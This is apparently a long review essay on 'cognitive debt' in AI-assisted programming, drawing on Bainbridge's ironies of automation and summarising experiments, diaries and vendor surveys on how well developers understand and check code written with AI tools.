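Many teams compromise by having the agent do the work while a person watches for mistakes. In 1983, Bainbridge explained why this is harder than it sounds, writing about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Automatic systems ran their normal operations, and a human operator was supposed to step in when something went wrong.

Operators' skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An expert who has spent years only watching may have become a beginner, and has to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. Someone called in by an alarm also lacks the running picture of the plant's current state that operators have when they control it by hand. Some operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their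 shift to build up that picture.

Monitoring an automated system is hard too. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called judging the computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the human monitor. If engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to say which of those decisions are wrong.

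She also worried that later supervisors of automated plants would never acquire the skills the first ones relied on, which came from running the plants by hand. This concerns general skill more than knowledge of one plant. The parallel with programming is close, because today's senior engineers learned to program without agents.

The programmer Vivek Haldar applies all this to coding in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*. He thinks the real trouble with agents is that they are almost good enough, so developers must watch for rare failures while losing the work that taught them what to watch for. If a reviewer reads ten pull requests a day and one in 200 contains a serious mistake, the reviewer will see one such mistake every four working weeks on average. A better agent would make fewer mistakes, but the reviewer would then have even less reason to look closely.

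The comparison with plants is limited. Bainbridge's operators often had minutes or seconds, and she concluded that people who aren't under time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". A developer can usually take an hour over a suspicious change, run it, question the agent, or undo it the next day. Every diff also contains something new, unlike a dial that stays still. The resemblance is closest during an outage, or when the queue of pull requests is so long that reviewers are always in a hurry. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, those who found monitoring agents more demanding also agreed more strongly that they approved code they didn't fully understand, though the survey can't show which caused which.

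Bainbridge's remedies apply fairly well to coding with AI. If people must check a computer's decisions, she wrote, the computer should make them using methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift to maintain their skills, and some developers now recommend regularly coding without AI for the same reason. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

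### Debt as a sensible risk

In his essay responding to Litt's talk, Haldar objects to the word "debt", or at least to its bad reputation. People take out mortgages to live in a house decades before they could pay for it in cash. Businesses borrow to grow, and people in finance call this leverage because it multiplies gains as well as losses. A start-up that doesn't yet know whether anyone wants its product would be foolish to spend months perfecting the code. Haldar thinks a team can reasonably borrow against its understanding in the same way, provided it knows the risk.

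He also doubts that forgetting is always a loss. Programmers stopped thinking about the machine instructions beneath their code long ago, and they got more done as a result. But compilers made that possible, and agents aren't yet as dependable as compilers.

Storey is closer to this view than the word "debt" suggests. She writes that her students were right to care more about quick feedback than clean code, and she leaves open how much cognitive debt is acceptable. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, says a team can either put more effort into each new feature or invest in regaining the knowledge. Suppose it takes eight hours to learn the shop's refund code properly, and not knowing it adds an hour to every change there. Learning the code first saves 22 hours if the shop will make thirty more changes, but it isn't worth the time if the shop will make only three.

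The mortgage comparison fails because a homeowner knows how much they owe and at what rate, while nobody can look up a team's cognitive debt. Osmani argues that technical debt is usually a conscious decision, whereas cognitive debt builds up over hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine and another pull request was waiting. The eight-hour sum also leaves out rare, expensive mistakes, such as a month of wrong refunds.

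So Haldar is right that a team can do without understanding some of its code, but it has to choose which parts. Willison suggests a rough rule. If code just fetches data and passes it on in a standard format, a developer can try it out and make a good guess at how it works. If developers don't understand the core of an application, planning anything new gets harder. By that rule, the shop could leave a holiday banner entirely to an agent and check the billing code closely. But the refund file would be easy to misjudge because it looks like routine arithmetic. The developer knows it is dangerous only because they once spent an evening fixing it.

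## Experiments on how well developers understand code made with AI

The argument against delegating coding to AI starts from the claim that people learn a program largely by changing it. Researchers can test that claim in an afternoon by setting a programming task, letting some participants use AI, and then questioning everyone about the code without AI access. In four of six recent experiments, participants who had used AI did clearly worse on the test. The other two experiments had the fewest participants and found no clear difference.

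### A small game, with an agent or nearly by hand

*(Im)Paired Programming* by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) describes the experiment closest to everyday work with a coding agent. The researchers gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game called zic-zac-zoe. It resembles tic-tac-toe, but the board has 25 squares, each player places two symbols per turn, and a full row or column wins.

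Half of the students worked with an agent that edited their files, summarized its changes and let them accept or reject each one. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of a few lines, so they had to write the game themselves or adapt the snippets. Both tools used GPT-4.1. The researchers chose a limited chatbot over no AI at all because people in no-AI groups often use ChatGPT anyway. Five students tried to get around the chatbot's restrictions through prompting.

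The students with the agent finished sooner, and their games met more of the 15 requirements. Each student then took an unannounced 12-question test on their own program, during which they could see only the snippets of it included in the questions.

| Question | Agent | Chatbot | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: which of these names occur in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% | 0.59 |
| Recall: which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% | 1.87 |
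| Reasoning: what is this piece of code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% | 0.83 |
| Reasoning: what would happen if this piece changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% | 0.03 |

The effect size is the gap between the groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. The agent group averaged about 67% across the four rows, and the chatbot group averaged about 84%.

In the second row, guessing would give 50%, so students in the agent group barely recognized their own code. Their programs were also longer, averaging 125 lines of JavaScript compared with 83, which gave them more to remember. But the gap between the groups remained when the researchers accounted for how well each student's game worked.

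Only the last row shows no clear difference. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves. The first explanation is unconvincing because the chatbot group found these questions harder than any others. It is more likely that students could work out the answers from general knowledge. For example, one question showed the line that centres the page and asked what would happen without it. Anyone who knows how web pages work can answer that, whether or not they wrote the line.

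The same is true of some questions about purpose. One was about how a style rule labelled "body" selects the parts of the page it applies to, which works the same way on every website. The chatbot group had just been writing such rules by hand, so part of the 23-point gap in the third row may come from recent practice in general web programming rather than better knowledge of the game.

### Extending the game without the agent

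The students then had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a rule that let players win by taking all four corners. This time everyone had only the chatbot. The agent group scored about 4 percentage points higher, or half a requirement out of 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71).

The agent group had a small lead despite knowing much less about their code because, according to Balepur and colleagues, two effects cancelled out. Those students started with a better game, which added about 18 points, but their weaker understanding took away about 20. When the researchers controlled for how well the first game worked, the agent group fell behind.

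The adjusted comparison is not entirely fair. Students who knew more web programming built better games with the chatbot, but nearly everyone who used the agent did well. Among students with fully working games, those who used the chatbot were therefore probably stronger programmers. The comparison also adjusts for scores on a 12-question web programming quiz, but a quiz that short measures skill only roughly.

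The unadjusted result also matters to a team deciding whether to use agents. Students who understood their code less still extended it about as well, because they had better code to extend. That might not hold for a program much larger than 125 lines, where someone can't reread everything before making a change.

Balepur and colleagues also looked at how students in the agent group worked. Almost all of them pasted parts of the task description into prompts at some point, and those who did averaged 65% on the questions. The nine who sometimes translated a requirement into technical terms, such as the name of the page element to change, averaged 74%. Six students sometimes accepted the agent's edits by typing another prompt without reviewing them, and they averaged 62%. Seven students accepted changes one file at a time and averaged 78%, still below the chatbot group's average.

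These groups are small and overlap. The students who reviewed file by file also already knew more about web programming, so careful review may be as much a sign of a good programmer as a cause of understanding. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored only 64%.

Students who used the agent reported understanding their code less well, and across both groups these self-ratings tended to match the test scores. They still preferred the agent. One rarely reviewed its changes despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

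### Bugs planted in familiar code

Developers have to find bugs more often than they have to pick out their own snippets from a pair. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, published in November 2026 by a team led by Oertel at the University of Rostock, measured how well people find bugs in code they wrote, code they made with AI and code they had never seen.

The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. The three small Java tasks were removing the final line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices from customer type and order size. Each person wrote one program by hand, made another with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They ran the model, Qwen3-32B, on their own machines, and participants had to copy the generated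 code into the project themselves.

Once a participant's two programs passed the tests, the experimenter planted four bugs in each, for example by changing a plus to a minus or reversing a condition. A ready-made solution to the third task contained five bugs. The participants hadn't known that they would have to look for bugs.

| | Handwritten | Made with the chat model | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
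| Bugs found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per bug found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| False alarms among the lines marked | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The times are estimates adjusted for the task, the order and each person's experience. Finding a bug took 28% longer in code made with the model than in handwritten code, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.043). It took more than twice as long in unseen code as in code made with the model, and the evidence for that difference is much stronger. So people learn something about code by prompting a model and fitting the result into a project, though less than they learn by writing it.

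Participants also programmed faster with the model, taking 14 and a half minutes on average instead of nearly 25. The bug hunt then took them two and a half minutes instead of two. At that rate, they would have to return to the code about twenty times to lose the ten minutes they had saved.

This calculation leaves out the bugs they missed. They missed one in five with the model and about one in nine without it. If one of those bugs sent wrong refunds to the shop's customers, dealing with it could easily take more than ten minutes. The programs were also only one function long, so rereading all the code was quick.

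About as many participants ran the program or its tests with the model as without it, so they didn't spend the time they saved on checking. Participants who kept more of the model's code or pasted more of the task description into their prompts were slower to find bugs, especially if they did both. Oertel and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, but its result agrees with what Balepur and colleagues saw.

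Memory seems to explain most of the advantage of handwritten code. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the bugs they found in handwritten programs and 34% of those they found in programs made with the model. That is roughly two bugs per handwritten program found from memory and one and a half found in other ways, compared with about one from memory and two in other ways for each program made with the model.

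The test favours people who remember their code, because the experimenter changed it after they had finished. Someone who remembers typing a plus sign will notice that it has become a minus. A real agent's mistakes are usually in the code from the start, so the developer has no correct version to remember. The Rostock result may therefore overstate how much writing code by hand helps people find such mistakes.

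### What the Rostock participants said

The researchers interviewed 33 of the participants. All said that in general they understand generated code less well than code they write. Nine said that generated code usually feels unfamiliar. One had found the unseen program easier to follow than the generated one and believed this was because a person had written it, but a model had written both.

Five said they had learned where to look for bugs from the mistakes they made while programming, much as the shop's developer learned to check the refunds after an earlier fault.

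Participants dealt with the difference in several ways. Eleven were more willing to give AI tasks that were simple, unimportant or easy to check, and often accepted that they would understand the result less well. Seven avoided AI on hobby projects or when learning something new. Another seven asked for smaller pieces of code, and six spent extra time studying the code.

Ten admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. One said that the tests had passed and that anything else was "a problem for my future self". People also fail to check AI output carefully outside programming. In experiments by Shaw and Nave, participants accepted an AI's wrong answers 73% of the time, as Osmani reports in *Cognitive Surrender* (2026).

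Before the bug hunt, participants rated their understanding of the two programs they had made. Eighteen of the 33 gave both the same rating, twelve rated the handwritten one higher, and three rated the generated one higher. Each additional point on the five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per bug. People's sense of how well they know their code is therefore a rough but useful guide, which makes accounts such as Willison's of getting lost in his own projects somewhat more credible.

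### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a different kind of knowledge. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with it. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the solution on request.

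On the quiz afterwards, engineers who had the AI assistant averaged 50%, and those without it averaged 67% (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). The engineers with the assistant finished only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing prompts.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Engineers without the assistant ran into more errors, including errors about how Trio works, and Anthropic suggests in its summary of the experiment that they probably learned by resolving them. The Rostock participants gave a similar explanation. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it had no commercial reason to hope for this result.

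Scores depended heavily on how people used the assistant:

| How they used it | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
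| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The seven who asked only about concepts scored nearly as well as the engineers without AI and were slightly faster. This isn't enough to recommend their approach to everyone, because participants chose their own approach and people who are curious about concepts might do well on such a quiz anyway. Engineer's Codex points out that the best score comes from just two people. It also objects that the quiz left out writing code, which AI helps with most, and that absorbing a 35-minute tutorial is hardly "skill formation".

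The second objection is fair, because the experiment's evidence about skills covers only the first half hour of learning. Anthropic acknowledges that a quiz right after the task may not predict later skill. Leaving out code writing matters less here, since an engineer who supervises agents mostly needs to read code and find faults in it.

### The same test after two days

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, repeated their test after 48 hours. They gave 55 computer science students, mostly beginners, half an hour for three short programming tasks in C. One group could use ChatGPT with GPT-4.5, and the other Google with its AI features switched off.

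The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programming tasks and the Google group 69%. But the Google group did better on a quiz about the tasks and their solutions, scoring 53% immediately and 52% two days later, while the ChatGPT group scored 41% and 39%. Both groups forgot very little between the quizzes, so the gap must have opened while they were working. However, the two quizzes were identical, and answering questions once helps people remember the answers, so both groups might have forgotten much more without the first quiz.

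In one question, students had to write down any line from their own program. Immediately after the programming task, 22 of the 26 students in the Google group, who had written their code by hand, could do it accurately, compared with 14 of the 29 in the ChatGPT group. Two days later, the numbers had fallen to 17 and 13.

The Google group also spent longer on the tasks, 24 minutes on average compared with 16. Perhaps they remembered more because they had looked at the code for longer. Bergh and Vassar didn't adjust for this, because saving time is part of what ChatGPT does. The same reasoning is also a reason not to adjust for first-task success in the zic-zac-zoe experiment, because the agent partly caused that success.

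About half of the ChatGPT group pasted in the instructions and accepted the answer. The rest wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar don't report quiz scores separately for the two halves, so the group's 41% average may combine two quite different scores.

### Two experiments with no clear loss

In the remaining experiments, people changed an existing program instead of writing a new one. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) gave 15 graduate students a sports web application of about 3,800 lines. Each student added one feature without AI and then a similar one with GitHub Copilot, which could suggest code in the editor or answer questions in a chat.

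With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the task in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their scores on questions about the application fell from 52% to 48%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59). But everyone used Copilot second, after half an hour in the same codebase, which should have raised their scores. Qiao and colleagues conclude that this order may have hidden some of the loss, although fatigue could have exaggerated it.

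The students who understood the application better with Copilot went back about 11 times each to look at code they had written or inserted, compared with about twice for the others. They spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's replies, compared with 24% for the others. There were only 15 students, though, and these differences might just reflect who was already a better programmer.

*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* by Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) reports an experiment in which 21 students added user registration to a web shop with almost 250 files. Eleven could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and ten had only ordinary web search. Afterwards, they sketched how the system fitted together and answered questions about the details. The ChatGPT group scored 59% and the other group 62%.

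Next, everyone had to add a login function without outside help. Only one student from the ChatGPT group and two from the other group managed it. That is too few successes to compare the groups, and the result mainly shows that the task was hard.

Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages hide large differences between people. They sorted the students into three types by how much they relied on AI to understand the system, plan the change and carry it out:

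- Three "self-sufficient" students could do all of this themselves. They scored 73% and were the only ones to complete the login task.
- Ten "understanding-gated" students understood the system and made their own plan, but needed help with the code. They scored 76%.
- Eight "AI-steered" students let ChatGPT take charge, or got lost without it. They scored 36%.

Four of the five AI-steered students who had ChatGPT completed the first task, and none of the three without it did. So finishing a feature was weak evidence that the student understood it.

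The scores of the three types are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers used the comprehension results, including the sketches, to define the types, so the types would be expected to differ in comprehension. Using ChatGPT during the experiment also can't explain why the three AI-steered students who worked without it understood less. They may have relied on AI too much for years, or may just have been less experienced.

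### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People | Subject of the test | With AI | Comparison group or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | Their own new program | about 67% | about 84% |
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 | Bugs planted in their own new program | 80% | 88.5% |
| Bergh and Vassar, first quiz | 55 | Three short tasks and their own solutions | 41% | 53% |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | A new library | 50% | 67% |
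| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | An existing application | 48% | 52% |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 | An existing application | 59% | 62% |

The percentages come from different tests, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. People with AI scored lower in every row. The gaps in the last two rows are small, but they don't contradict the other four, because each experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a true loss of ten points or more.

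Using AI may also affect understanding differently in new and existing code. People who write a small program by hand decide on every line, and a test on that program covers exactly what they decided. In the sports application, a student's feature took about 75 of the 3,800 lines. Most of the questions were about the rest, which nobody in the experiment had written and which students only skimmed in half an hour, with or without Copilot. Writing the feature by hand couldn't teach them much about the existing code.

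If that is right, the large losses apply best to projects that agents build from scratch, such as the one at OpenAI. On an older codebase, making one change by hand teaches a developer little. The shop's developer learned the code by changing it for three years, and a half-hour task can't reproduce that experience.

The comparison groups also differed in how many people completed the task. In the web shop experiment, six of the ten students without ChatGPT failed to add registration. Someone who spends two hours stuck may not learn much more about a system than someone who pastes in an answer. In Rostock, everyone had to produce a working program before the bug hunt, so the handwritten code always came from someone who had solved the problem.

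Finally, the gap depends on the type of question. It was 37 points when students had to recognize their own snippets and 1 point when they had to predict the effect of a change. Qiao and colleagues also asked students to predict what would happen without a piece of code, where the loss was 7 points, which could be chance. Recall is weaker evidence of understanding than prediction, so the largest gap comes from one of the weaker measures. The losses weren't limited to memory, though. Shen and Tamkin's engineers lost most on debugging, and remembering a line of code isn't enough to find out why it fails.

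### Months of professional work, with a current agent

None of these experiments resembles the situation that worries people most, in which experienced developers maintain a large system for months or years while agents write the code. Cognitive debt in such a system would take far longer than an afternoon to build up. Most participants were students, and the professionals worked on a single function or an unfamiliar library. The longest delay before a test was two days.

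The experiments also used old tools. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Qwen3-32B are all much weaker than current models, and in most of the experiments people had to copy code from a chat or accept suggestions one at a time. A current agent could build zic-zac-zoe from one prompt and test it in a browser, leaving the student with nothing to do. The student would probably learn even less that way. Oertel and colleagues mention that a stronger model might instead write code closer to what developers expect, which would make it easier to understand.

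The gap could grow or shrink over months. Several of the Rostock participants expected it to widen with the size of the task, and a team that never works in its code has no way to catch up. It could also shrink, because people forget code they wrote themselves, and developers who use agents may gradually learn a system by reviewing changes and dealing with failures.

Every experiment also took the AI away for the test, or most of its abilities in zic-zac-zoe. That is the right way to measure what someone knows, but developers normally keep their agents. A current agent would probably find most of the bugs planted in Rostock within a minute. The more important question for a team is whether developers who understand the system get better results from the same agent than developers who don't. To test that, an experiment would give everyone the same agent and vary how well they know the code.

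The experiments also didn't test whether developers knew reasons that came from outside the code. Participants got all their requirements from a written task description, and none from a source like the accountant's phone call. Everyone worked alone, so the experiments can't show what happens to a team's shared knowledge.

Balepur and colleagues suggest giving people a comprehension quiz after every few projects, and their software can already write questions about a person's own code. A company could use something similar to quiz its engineers on pull requests they approved a month earlier. This would measure how much they remember, but to find out whether agents are responsible for what they forget, the company would also need some engineers to keep writing code by hand.

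## Observations, diaries and surveys of developers at work

Some researchers have watched developers working with AI, read their diaries or asked them about their work. Their evidence is closer to ordinary working life than the comprehension experiments are, and some of it covers weeks instead of an afternoon. But they didn't test whether anyone understood the code, as researchers did in the experiments by taking the AI away and testing what people knew.

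### Checking the app instead of the code

In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded 11 students with development experience in two 20-minute sessions each. In one, the students used Cursor's agent, which edited the files itself. In the other, they used GitHub Copilot's chat, which answered questions and suggested changes for them to apply. Each student worked on their own project in one session and on an unfamiliar web application in the other.

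The researchers divided the sessions into interaction cycles, each covering whatever a student checked between writing one prompt and the next. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent for the discount, reads the agent's summary, places a test order in the browser and then types another request. That cycle includes the AI's output and the running app, but not the code. The 22 sessions contained 187 cycles with at least one check.

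| Share of cycles in which students looked at | With the chat | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, on their own project | 73% | 29% |
| Code, on the unfamiliar application | 62% | 34% |
| The running app, on both projects together | 47% | 83% |

When using the chat, students most often cycled from the prompt to the AI's output and then to the code. When using the agent, they most often went straight from the prompt to the app without looking at the AI's output or the code.

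The two figures for students' own projects come from different students, because no student used both tools on their own project. But Schutz and colleagues also compared each student's two sessions and found the same shift away from the code (p = 0.006).

When students used the chat on their own projects, they asked how the code worked in about a quarter of their prompts. None of the 29 prompts to the agent included such a question, and nine in ten were about the app, such as a request to make a shadow a little bigger.

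### Why reading less may not mean understanding less

Schutz and colleagues didn't measure comprehension, and there are several reasons not to treat code reading as a substitute for it.

The researchers counted moving between files as reading code, but students using the chat had to open files to make the changes, so some of that movement was probably a search for the right place to paste something. The researchers counted diffs as AI output, so a student who studied every line the agent had changed, but never opened the file, would appear not to have read any code. The share of cycles also doesn't show how long or how carefully anyone read.

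Students may also have learned something useful from the app, because a person who tries out each change learns what the program does, even if not how it works. But they can miss errors in anything they don't try. A test order in the shop would show the 5% discount, but the owner would see the wrong refund only by testing a return.

Still, the shift is somewhat concerning, because in the zic-zac-zoe experiment the few students who sometimes skipped reviewing the agent's edits knew their code less well than the few who reviewed file by file.

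### What the EEG added

The students wore EEG headsets, which recorded their brains' electrical activity. This gave the researchers two measures that don't depend on people's opinions of their own work.

The first was cognitive load, or the demand on a person's working memory. The researchers estimated it from the ratio of two brain rhythms. On students' own projects, the ratio was typically about 2.6 times its resting level with the agent and 2.0 with the chat. On the unfamiliar application, it was 1.6 times its resting level with the agent and 1.3 with the chat. The gap was widest while students were writing prompts or looking at the app. So the students who read less code don't seem to have had an easier time, although developers often say that agents reduce their mental effort.

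The second measure compared activity in the left and right sides of the front of the brain, which psychologists use as a sign of whether someone is drawn to an activity or wants to avoid it. Students working on their own projects showed signs of being drawn to the work with the chat, but stayed close to neutral with the agent. Schutz and colleagues call this "interest atrophy".

That name overstates the result, because atrophy is a decline over time and the sessions lasted 20 minutes. The headset recorded no usable signal for two of the five students who used the agent on their own projects, so the EEG comparison is between three students with the agent and six others with the chat. The researchers sensibly describe the differences without testing whether they could be due to chance. Even a perfect recording would measure effort and interest, not whether a student could explain the code.

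### Eight weeks of student diaries

In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) analyzed 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden. Over eight weeks, teams of four to six built an app with features such as mood tracking and step counting. They could use any AI tools, and most often mentioned ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and GitHub Copilot. The diaries didn't count toward their grades, so students had less reason to make themselves look good.

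Ahmad identifies four habits that leave a team understanding less than it needs to:

- Students add code to the project without knowing why it works.
- They paste a fragment into a chat that can't see the rest of the project, and then have to adapt an answer they don't fully understand.
- They stop reading documentation and working through errors themselves.
- They miss the AI's mistakes because they don't know enough to spot them.

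The diaries can show problems that appear too late for an afternoon's experiment to detect. One student's AI-written code worked well until the student wanted to change it and struggled with even the simplest syntax of the programming language. That student lacked general programming skill as well as knowledge of the project, a distinction the term "comprehension debt" tends to obscure.

Ahmad also describes using AI for explanations, a habit that improves understanding. One student rewrote the AI's code and made sure to understand it before using it. Another saw no problem with using AI, calling it "just a time saver" as long as "I understand the code".

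Ahmad doesn't report how many students had each habit, so each could apply to five students or a hundred. The evidence for the fourth habit is particularly weak because most of the students quoted on it had caught the problem. They were warning that AI makes mistakes or describing how they had corrected some. At least one diary also compares Gemini with GPT-4, which is far weaker than the models in current agents. Tools that can read the whole project should have made the second habit less common.

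### Approval as a reflex

*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports on a 90-minute discussion about designing software with AI, held at a conference on software patterns in Germany in July 2026. Eighteen of the 22 participants filled in a questionnaire. Of these 18, twelve were academics and six worked in industry. They had a median of 14 years' experience in software development, but only six used AI every day.

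One participant brought up cognitive debt, and van Heesch and colleagues suggest that it builds up in three ways. People accept a decision because it sounds plausible, or they think about it so briefly that they soon forget it. They also give what the researchers call "fly-by approval", where an agent asks for confirmation so often that people agree automatically, as they do with cookie banners. This is the researchers' interpretation of the discussion, and they didn't observe anyone approving changes.

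Participants also described a loss of shared knowledge, which the experiments couldn't detect. Junior developers now ask the AI the questions they used to take to more experienced colleagues, who passed on some of their experience when they answered.

### Developers who accept not knowing

Some participants in the focus group were comfortable with understanding less. One accepted things they didn't fully understand if they could estimate that the "blast radius", the damage a mistake could do, was limited. Another didn't mind not knowing what was inside a component, as long as it was contained and they could measure its behavior from outside. The group was divided about skills. One participant asked, "Why would I do something that the thing can do itself?", while others kept certain tasks for themselves because they feared losing the ability to do them.

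Practitioners who write about cognitive debt often distinguish risky code from harmless code in a similar way. One source in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues lists logins, payments, data deletion and changes to a database's structure as areas where a person needs to take firm ownership. Others accept a shallower understanding of prototypes that will soon be thrown away. A developer who commented on Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* now uses agents only for "low risk, annoying changes", such as writing simple containers for data.

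These developers' choice is reasonable if they can tell which code is low-risk, but that is hard with code like the shop's refund file.

A few writers in the review reject the idea that AI is the cause. One calls cognitive debt a human problem that AI amplifies, and another blames broken habits and processes. Many more developers probably notice no loss, but Tavantzis and colleagues were unlikely to find them because they searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", which people who feel they understand their code have little reason to use. They kept 76 of 135 candidate sources, and no forum discussion met their criteria.

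Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, draws on more than four million posts and comments from Hacker News and Reddit, as well as engineers' own writing. Desikan argues that AI affects developers differently depending on their position. Willison, who chooses his own projects, can run four agents at once, though he is worn out by about eleven in the morning. A junior engineer at a large company in San Francisco felt like "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing on a manager's instructions. This engineer has less say over what to build than Willison and fewer years of earlier practice to fall back on. Forum users aren't a representative sample, and Desikan notes that Hacker News leans toward founders and senior people.

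Experienced developers may also delegate less work to agents. Schutz and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which professionals who used agents kept control of the design and implementation. If so, 11 students in a laboratory may be a poor guide to how professionals check an agent's work.

### Surveys from companies that sell a remedy

The most direct figure on understanding in large companies comes from a survey commissioned by Undo, which sells debugging tools. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran it, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). In July and August 2026, it questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, mission-critical software. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, gives the main results:

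- On average, 35% of AI-generated code reached production before the engineers fully comprehended it.
- Engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code.
- In the previous six months, 81% of the organizations had had an outage or other incident linked to AI coding tools.
- Release cycles were no faster than before AI at 79% of them.

The 35% is a manager's guess about what other people understand, since no company keeps records of comprehension. It also has no baseline. Teams never fully understood all their handwritten code either, and there is no matching figure for how much of the code they didn't fully understand went into production. A large company makes thousands of changes in six months, so having at least one AI-linked incident in that time is weak evidence of how often AI code fails. Nobody can tell whether debugging takes longer now, either, without the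 debugging hours from before AI.

In *Runtime Context to Make Coding Agents Work with Complex Code*, Undo advertises a product that it says gives agents a precise record of what a program did when it ran, and makes finding the causes of faults up to 100 times faster. In the company's survey, 93% of the leaders said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis. That may well be true, but Undo has a commercial interest in the finding, because this is the complaint most likely to sell its product.

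Three other software companies have published surveys on AI-written code. The figures on checking come from the *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) by SonarSource, the company behind the experiment on tidy code. *AI code praised in review, but faults rise in production* (Tarre, 2026) describes a survey by New Relic, and *The AI Coding Paradox* presents one by Qodo.

| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | A main result |
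|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Debugging tools | 300 engineering leaders, US and UK | 35% of AI code goes live before engineers fully comprehend it |
| Sonar | Automatic code checking | 1,149 developers worldwide | 48% always verify AI code before committing it |
| New Relic | Monitoring of running software | 200 technology decision-makers, US | 78% had more incidents once AI code went live |
| Qodo | Code review tools | 500 engineers and engineering leaders, US | Confidence in AI code and scrutiny of it are both rising |

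Each company reports a problem at the stage of work its own product is meant to help with. The companies chose the questions, though that doesn't make the answers false.

Sonar's survey is the most useful for judging how much AI-written code developers check, because it asked them about their own behavior. About half said they at least sometimes commit AI code without verifying it, although 96% don't fully trust it. ITPro reports that 38% said AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's, and 61% agreed that it often looks correct but isn't reliable.

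"Verifying" could mean anything from running the tests to reading every line. Proofs of concept were among the most common uses of AI, so some of the unverified code may not have mattered much. Developers answered the survey in October 2025, before many teams let agents write most of their code. *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* shows that Sonar invited its own user community to take part. People who use a code checker may care more about verification than most, in which case 48% is too high for developers in general.

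New Relic's respondents often rated AI code above human code at review, yet most had more incidents later. One explanation is that polished code gets less scrutiny. A developer in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues admitted to feeling this effect when opening a colleague's AI-assisted pull request. But a company that ships much more code will also tend to have more incidents, even if its reviewers are just as careful. Qodo's result counts against the first explanation, since it suggests that teams check AI code more closely as they come to trust it.

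### Unnoticed losses and incomplete logs

People can be badly wrong about how AI affects their work. In a randomized trial cited by Schutz and colleagues, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A loss of understanding should be even harder to notice, because a developer who always has an agent rarely finds out what they could do without one.

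The developer Namanyay Goel realized during a ChatGPT outage that he had stopped reading documentation and was pasting error messages into a chatbot instead of working out what they meant, Desikan recounts. Engineers at AI companies describe similar changes in themselves. Osmani, who works at Anthropic, wrote that nothing in his working day "forces critical thinking on me now", according to TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'*. He has written about this problem for months, so he is more likely than most to look for it in himself.

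The Rostock participants' ratings of their own understanding showed that self-reports have some value, but those participants had just finished writing a one-function program. Developers would find it much harder to rate their understanding of a system that agents have been changing for a year.

Logs avoid the problem of faulty self-assessment. Schutz and colleagues cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 real sessions with AI in code editors, in which developers delegated diagnosis, comprehension and validation to the AI, as well as coding. The sample is much larger than in any of the experiments, and the developers weren't changing their behavior for a researcher. But a log of what developers asked can't show whether they remembered the answers.

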